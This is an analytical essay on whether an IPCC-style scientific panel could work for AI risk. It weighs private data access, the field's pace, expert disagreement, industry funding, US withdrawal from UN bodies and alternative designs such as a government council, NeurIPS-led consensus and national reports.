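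Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but governments run the organisation and negotiate the summaries. Suleyman and Schmidt, who wanted researchers rather than diplomats or political appointees to run an AI panel, were therefore only partly right to say that the IPCC works that way. The German research institute SWP (2025) describes a core function of the IPCC as creating a consensus that is scientifically authoritative and politically legitimate, which takes more than a good summary of the literature. Bak-Coleman and colleagues wanted governments to be part of the AI panel, while Suleyman and Schmidt wanted them mostly to read its reports.

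*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) came out of a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. It proposed that the UN run a slow, broad process like the IPCC's, and that a separate body publish a yearly report by independent scientists on the risks of advanced AI. Pouget and colleagues doubted that one body could do both. In April 2025, Morse and colleagues tried to combine the two in one UN panel, with a council of governments above a committee of independent experts.

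None of these authors sets out the case as a list of premises, but it seems to need these six:

1. There is a body of public science on AI for a panel to assess.
2. The science changes slowly enough that an assessment is still useful when it comes out.
3. Experts agree enough about questions and methods to reach shared conclusions.
4. Enough of the experts are independent of AI companies.
5. The countries that matter most take part.
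6. Governments that help to produce an assessment are more likely to act on it.

If all six hold, an AI panel built like the IPCC should help governments make better decisions. Suleyman and Schmidt could do without the last one, but anyone who wants a plenary of governments needs it.

### Public science and private data

Climate scientists get most of their data from weather stations, satellites and ice cores, and public money pays for nearly all of it. But AI companies keep much of the best evidence on AI to themselves. Bommasani (2025) notes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that researchers submitted more than 25,000 papers in 2025 to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, yet there was still very little evidence on what people use the main models for.

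Suleyman and Schmidt expected a trusted panel to make openness the norm before any law required it. The IPCC is poor evidence for this, since it never had to persuade companies to share internal data. Pouget and colleagues suggest that an intermediary collect confidential data from companies, then filter, combine and anonymise it before passing it on.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risks of advanced AI. Some cited the Aviation Safety Reporting System as a precedent. NASA runs it because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. A similar system for AI seems more promising than relying on a panel's prestige, although it would cover only the incidents that people choose to report.

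Even the public evidence is often poorly suited to estimating risk. Jackson and colleagues explain that most tests compare models under controlled conditions, while a risk estimate has to account for attackers who adapt and defenders who respond. Researchers can't calculate an expected number of break-ins from a high score on a hacking test alone.

So there is plenty of public science for a panel to assess, but it is weakest on the most advanced systems, the ones Suleyman and Schmidt most wanted governments to understand.

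### Keeping up with the subject

Pouget and colleagues say an IPCC cycle takes five to seven years. If a panel had started a cycle when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it would finish between late 2027 and late 2029, and it would have to stop adding new papers months before that.

Few people want to assess the newest models on the IPCC's timetable. In Noema, supporters of a Global AI Observatory model it on the IPCC but want it to work far faster and more iteratively. Morse and colleagues propose that each working group publish a report and update it six months later. Participants in the risk workshop generally thought that a fixed calendar was not enough and that events should also trigger updates, such as the release of a much more capable model or evidence that an important assumption was wrong.

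A slow report could still be useful on some subjects. The effects of AI on wages, for example, may take years to measure properly, and last year's figures remain relevant. The pace of AI is therefore a reason not to copy the IPCC's timetable for every subject, but it is not a reason to reject assessments altogether.

### Whether experts agree enough

AI researchers disagree about basic things. When Bommasani wrote, some expected AI to displace human labour entirely by 2027, while others expected it to be an important but normal technology. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently and reached a consensus only through sustained effort. He also thinks people with different views of the future can agree on what to measure. For example, they could work out which safety tests are reliable enough for a law to require.

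Another of his examples is how to decide which models a law should cover. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some researchers think such thresholds work if regulators design them well, and others think the amount of computing is a poor guide to risk. Evidence could help to settle this question.

But the comparison with climate science makes AI research look slightly more mature than it is. Climate scientists disagreed about the size of an effect but agreed on the basic physics, and they could test their models against records of past decades. Jackson and colleagues explain that nobody can test a model of AI catastrophe like this, because no such catastrophe has happened and the near misses are poorly documented. AI is also a less well-defined subject. A database at the Massachusetts Institute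 of Technology lists about 1,600 AI risks, according to The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, although many entries overlap.

A panel may reach consensus by leaving out the most worrying possibilities. For *A Model at its Limits* (2025), Bremer and Wagner interviewed nine IPCC authors, some of whom had worked on all six of its assessments. Asked why the climate sometimes seems to change faster than expected, they said that individual models had included such outcomes, but the IPCC had cut off these "tails" when it summarised the models together. That scientific caution may not lead to cautious policy, since a city planning its flood defences needs to know about unlikely floods.

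Participants in the AI workshop also thought that the IPCC had understated the pace of climate change compared with the upper range of projections. But its first report, in 1990, projected warming of about 0.3 °C a decade if nothing was done, and the world has warmed more slowly than that, partly because greenhouse gases built up more slowly than the report assumed.

The problem could be worse for AI, where experts disagree most about extreme risks. Suppose three groups put the yearly chance of some catastrophe at 0.1, 0.5 and 10 per cent. A text they could all sign might give only the middle figure, or call the risk "low but uncertain". A government deciding whether to prepare would want to know that one group put the chance at 10 per cent, and why.

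Jackson and colleagues recommend keeping several risk models and showing where they differ. Two models may give very different totals and still rank precautions in the same order, which is enough for many decisions. The IPCC already works with many independently built models, which the workshop's participants liked. An AI panel could do the same without requiring everyone to agree on a single summary.

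### Whether enough experts are independent

According to Hughes and colleagues, most IPCC authors work for governments and universities, and relatively few work for private companies. In AI, companies employ many of the leading researchers and fund much of the work outside their own laboratories. Oweke argues that this funding has pushed research towards commercial uses and away from AI's effects on society.

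The proposal for an AI safety panel came partly from industry. Of the seven people who signed the 2023 principles, Suleyman, Schmidt and Amodei had run companies that develop AI. This may explain why the duty to protect corporate intellectual property appears under the heading "Impartial", though it doesn't make the principles wrong. Companies would be comfortable with such a panel, but others might prefer one that sometimes published information a company wanted to keep private.

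Conflict-of-interest rules can keep company employees off a panel, but they don't change who paid for the research the panel reads. To change that, governments would have to fund more independent research, which would take years to produce results.

### The United States leaves

The United States is home to most of the leading AI developers, and its government has been leaving international scientific bodies. Its withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026, a year after President Trump gave notice. Earlier that month, he ordered withdrawal from the IPCC, IPBES and the UN climate convention, which the IPCC's reports inform.

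The United States hardened its position on the UN AI Panel at about the same time. The General Assembly had created the Panel without a vote in August 2025. Trump addressed the Assembly the following month, and Bommasani thought his remarks might jeopardise the Panel's role. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour.

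A vote in November was much closer, with a General Assembly committee approving a draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia had proposed the draft, which concerned support for the Panel and the Global Dialogue, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. European governments had backed the Panel in February, so many of the 57 were probably voting against the draft or its sponsor rather than the Panel. The result is still awkward for a body meant to give all governments a common starting point.

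American experts can take part without their government, as they do at both the IPCC and the UN AI Panel. But American officials have less reason to read a report they had no part in. The US government could also act on findings about the leading developers more easily than any other government, but it has said it does not want the UN involved.

An IPCC-style plenary would not obviously have helped. The IPCC decides by consensus, so its members have to accommodate every strongly held objection, as Hughes and colleagues note. A government that wants a weak report can therefore do more to weaken the text as a member than as an outsider. If the United States had joined a plenary on AI while opposing its work, other governments might have had to choose between a vague summary and no summary.

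Some people worry that a panel resembling the IPCC would inherit the political fight over climate change. In an online discussion of *The intergovernmental panel on global catastrophic risks*, one commenter said this made it risky to give another issue institutions that look like those for climate. Another replied that the IPCC was a target of polarisation, not its cause, and that opponents of climate action would have been just as active without the IPCC. The UN AI Panel gives this reply some support, because the United States voted against appointing its members even though the panel has no plenary and negotiates nothing with governments.

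### What governments gain by taking part

Hughes and colleagues make the best case for involving governments. For their paper on the planned panel on drug-resistant infections, they consulted IPCC insiders and researchers who study the organisation. They concluded that the people who will have to act on an assessment should help produce it.

Much of the benefit of the IPCC process comes before governments approve a summary. To comment on a draft, a government has to find officials who understand the subject, get different departments to read the science, and work out a national position. By the time the report appears, those officials feel it is partly theirs. Some developing countries cannot afford large scientific assessments of their own, so reviewing IPCC drafts may be their main chance to build expertise.

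It also matters which officials take part. Most of the IPCC's national contacts work in environment or climate departments or weather offices, and some have little authority over other ministries. An AI panel could face the same problem if its contacts worked in small digital ministries with no authority over schools, hospitals or the police.

The IPCC also had somewhere to send its findings. Its first report came out in 1990, and governments agreed a climate convention two years later. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, they now use IPCC reports formally when they review collective progress every five years. No comparable AI treaty is waiting for the UN AI Panel's reports, and the Global Dialogue is a forum for discussion. Governments could negotiate every line of an AI summary and then have no agreed decision to apply it to. (The IPCC did exist for four years before there was a climate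 convention, so an assessment can come first.)

The IPCC's own authors are less sure that this involvement leads to action. Those Bremer and Wagner interviewed were frustrated that emissions had kept rising through more than 30 years of reports, and some critics have called for abandoning the work as futile. The interviewees valued the rule against prescribing policy because it protects their authority, but some found it constraining when they thought the evidence clearly showed what governments should do.

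Bremer and Wagner interviewed only nine people, mostly senior men from Europe, and call their work a pilot study. The IPCC also isn't responsible for everything governments failed to do, and nobody knows how high emissions would have been without it. Still, the interviews suggest that governments won't necessarily act on a text they have approved.

Governments can also use their role in the process to weaken the findings. Participants in the AI workshop said that the IPCC's consensus rule had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred conservative estimates of risk. They expected an AI panel to face similar pressure from both governments and companies. The IPCC's summary has to agree with the chapters, so its authors can refuse to add a false sentence, but a government can still get a true one deleted. Bremer and Wagner found that governments more typically ask for deletions.

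Kari De Pryck, one of the researchers whom Hughes and colleagues consulted, suggested that governments approve the outline and comment on drafts, while the authors decide the final text. This would preserve most of the learning inside ministries, but it would also make it easier for governments to disown the conclusions.

### Is the UN AI Panel too far from governments?

Many critics of the IPCC think governments have too much power over it, but Oweke has the opposite worry about the UN AI Panel. He argues that scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, but that complete isolation from governments can make their findings irrelevant to policy.

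In 2024, Pouget and colleagues warned that a purely scientist-led process at the UN might dilute the content on AI risks and lack the legitimacy that comes from involving member states. The UN then built something quite close to that. Their concern about content looks exaggerated so far, since the Panel chose loss of control as the subject of its first brief, but their concern about legitimacy looks more reasonable after the vote in November.

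Morse and colleagues meant their proposed council to solve this. The General Assembly would elect 40 governments to three-year terms, with a norm of including the leading AI countries. The council would approve the experts and the final report. Morse and colleagues based it on the bodies that oversee civil aviation and nuclear energy, whose councils have 36 and 35 member governments.

The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the 40-member council voted to change it, and any member could add a footnote of dissent. Changing the text would take 27 votes, so one government could not remove a finding it disliked. But approving the whole report would also take 27 votes, so a bloc of 14 could hold it up. The footnotes are the cleverest part of the plan, because they would let a government object in public without making the text vaguer for everyone else. However, about 150 UN members would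 have no seat, and their officials would miss much of the learning that Hughes and colleagues value.

### Several bodies instead of one

Pouget and colleagues would give up on a single authoritative voice. Their UN report would take several years and cover benefits as well as risks, with governments deeply involved. The annual report on advanced AI would go to independent scientists, who could discuss uncertain forecasts without negotiating them. The UN could then use the annual report as evidence for its own. They compared three possible hosts for it:

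| Possible host | Competent | Independent | Robust in political disputes | Globally inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD, a group of mainly rich countries | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council, a non-governmental network of scientific bodies | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The ratings are rough, and the one for the institutes' robustness is now the most outdated. In 2025 Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names, and the American institute changed its emphasis under Trump.

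Having two reports means paying for both and explaining any disagreement between them. A government could also quote whichever report suited it. Pouget and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they think one organisation would do both jobs badly, although they would choose a UN report if there could be only one.

The International AI Safety Report and the UN AI Panel's reports don't divide the work in this way. Independent scientists are responsible for both, and nobody has started the slow report that governments would help to write.

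Bommasani would rather have researchers organise the search for consensus themselves, at NeurIPS. He suggests starting with a standing working group, a special category for papers on AI policy, and debates with surveys of attendees. More than 16,000 people attended the conference in 2024, so a survey could show how many experts hold a minority view, a number that jointly written reports often hide. He regards the International AI Safety Report as the best existing summary of the evidence and would leave the task of summarising to it.

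This plan gives up almost all government involvement and relies on NeurIPS, a conference that gets much of its funding from the AI industry. Bommasani thinks NeurIPS could manage this roughly as it manages conflicts of interest when reviewing papers, but a company has much more at stake in a rule that could delay its next model than in one paper. Computer scientists are well placed to judge whether a safety test is valid but have no special knowledge of how AI affects wages or schools, so the plan works best if the conference keeps to technical questions, as Bommasani intends.

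The International Science Council's *A framework for evaluating rapidly developing digital and related technologies* (2023) proposes something more modest. The council would maintain a checklist of possible risks and benefits, which governments, companies and others could apply to new technologies. It could update the list quickly, without anyone's approval. But the paper says this would not be an assessment body, and a checklist can remind a minister to consider a risk without showing how large the risk is.

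Governments could also assess AI at home and report the results to the UN, as they already do for epidemic risks. In her article for The Global Observatory, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN's university suggests that the UN AI Panel could begin with global risks and add national reports later. National reports would show how a country's own laws were working, which a global report might miss. However, they would be hard to compare, and a government reporting on its own policies has a reason to rate them favourably. Fournier-Tombs also suggests that existing observatories at the OECD and UNESCO could collect the same measurements across many countries. That would make comparison easier, but the data collection would need funding, and governments would have less control over what it showed about them.
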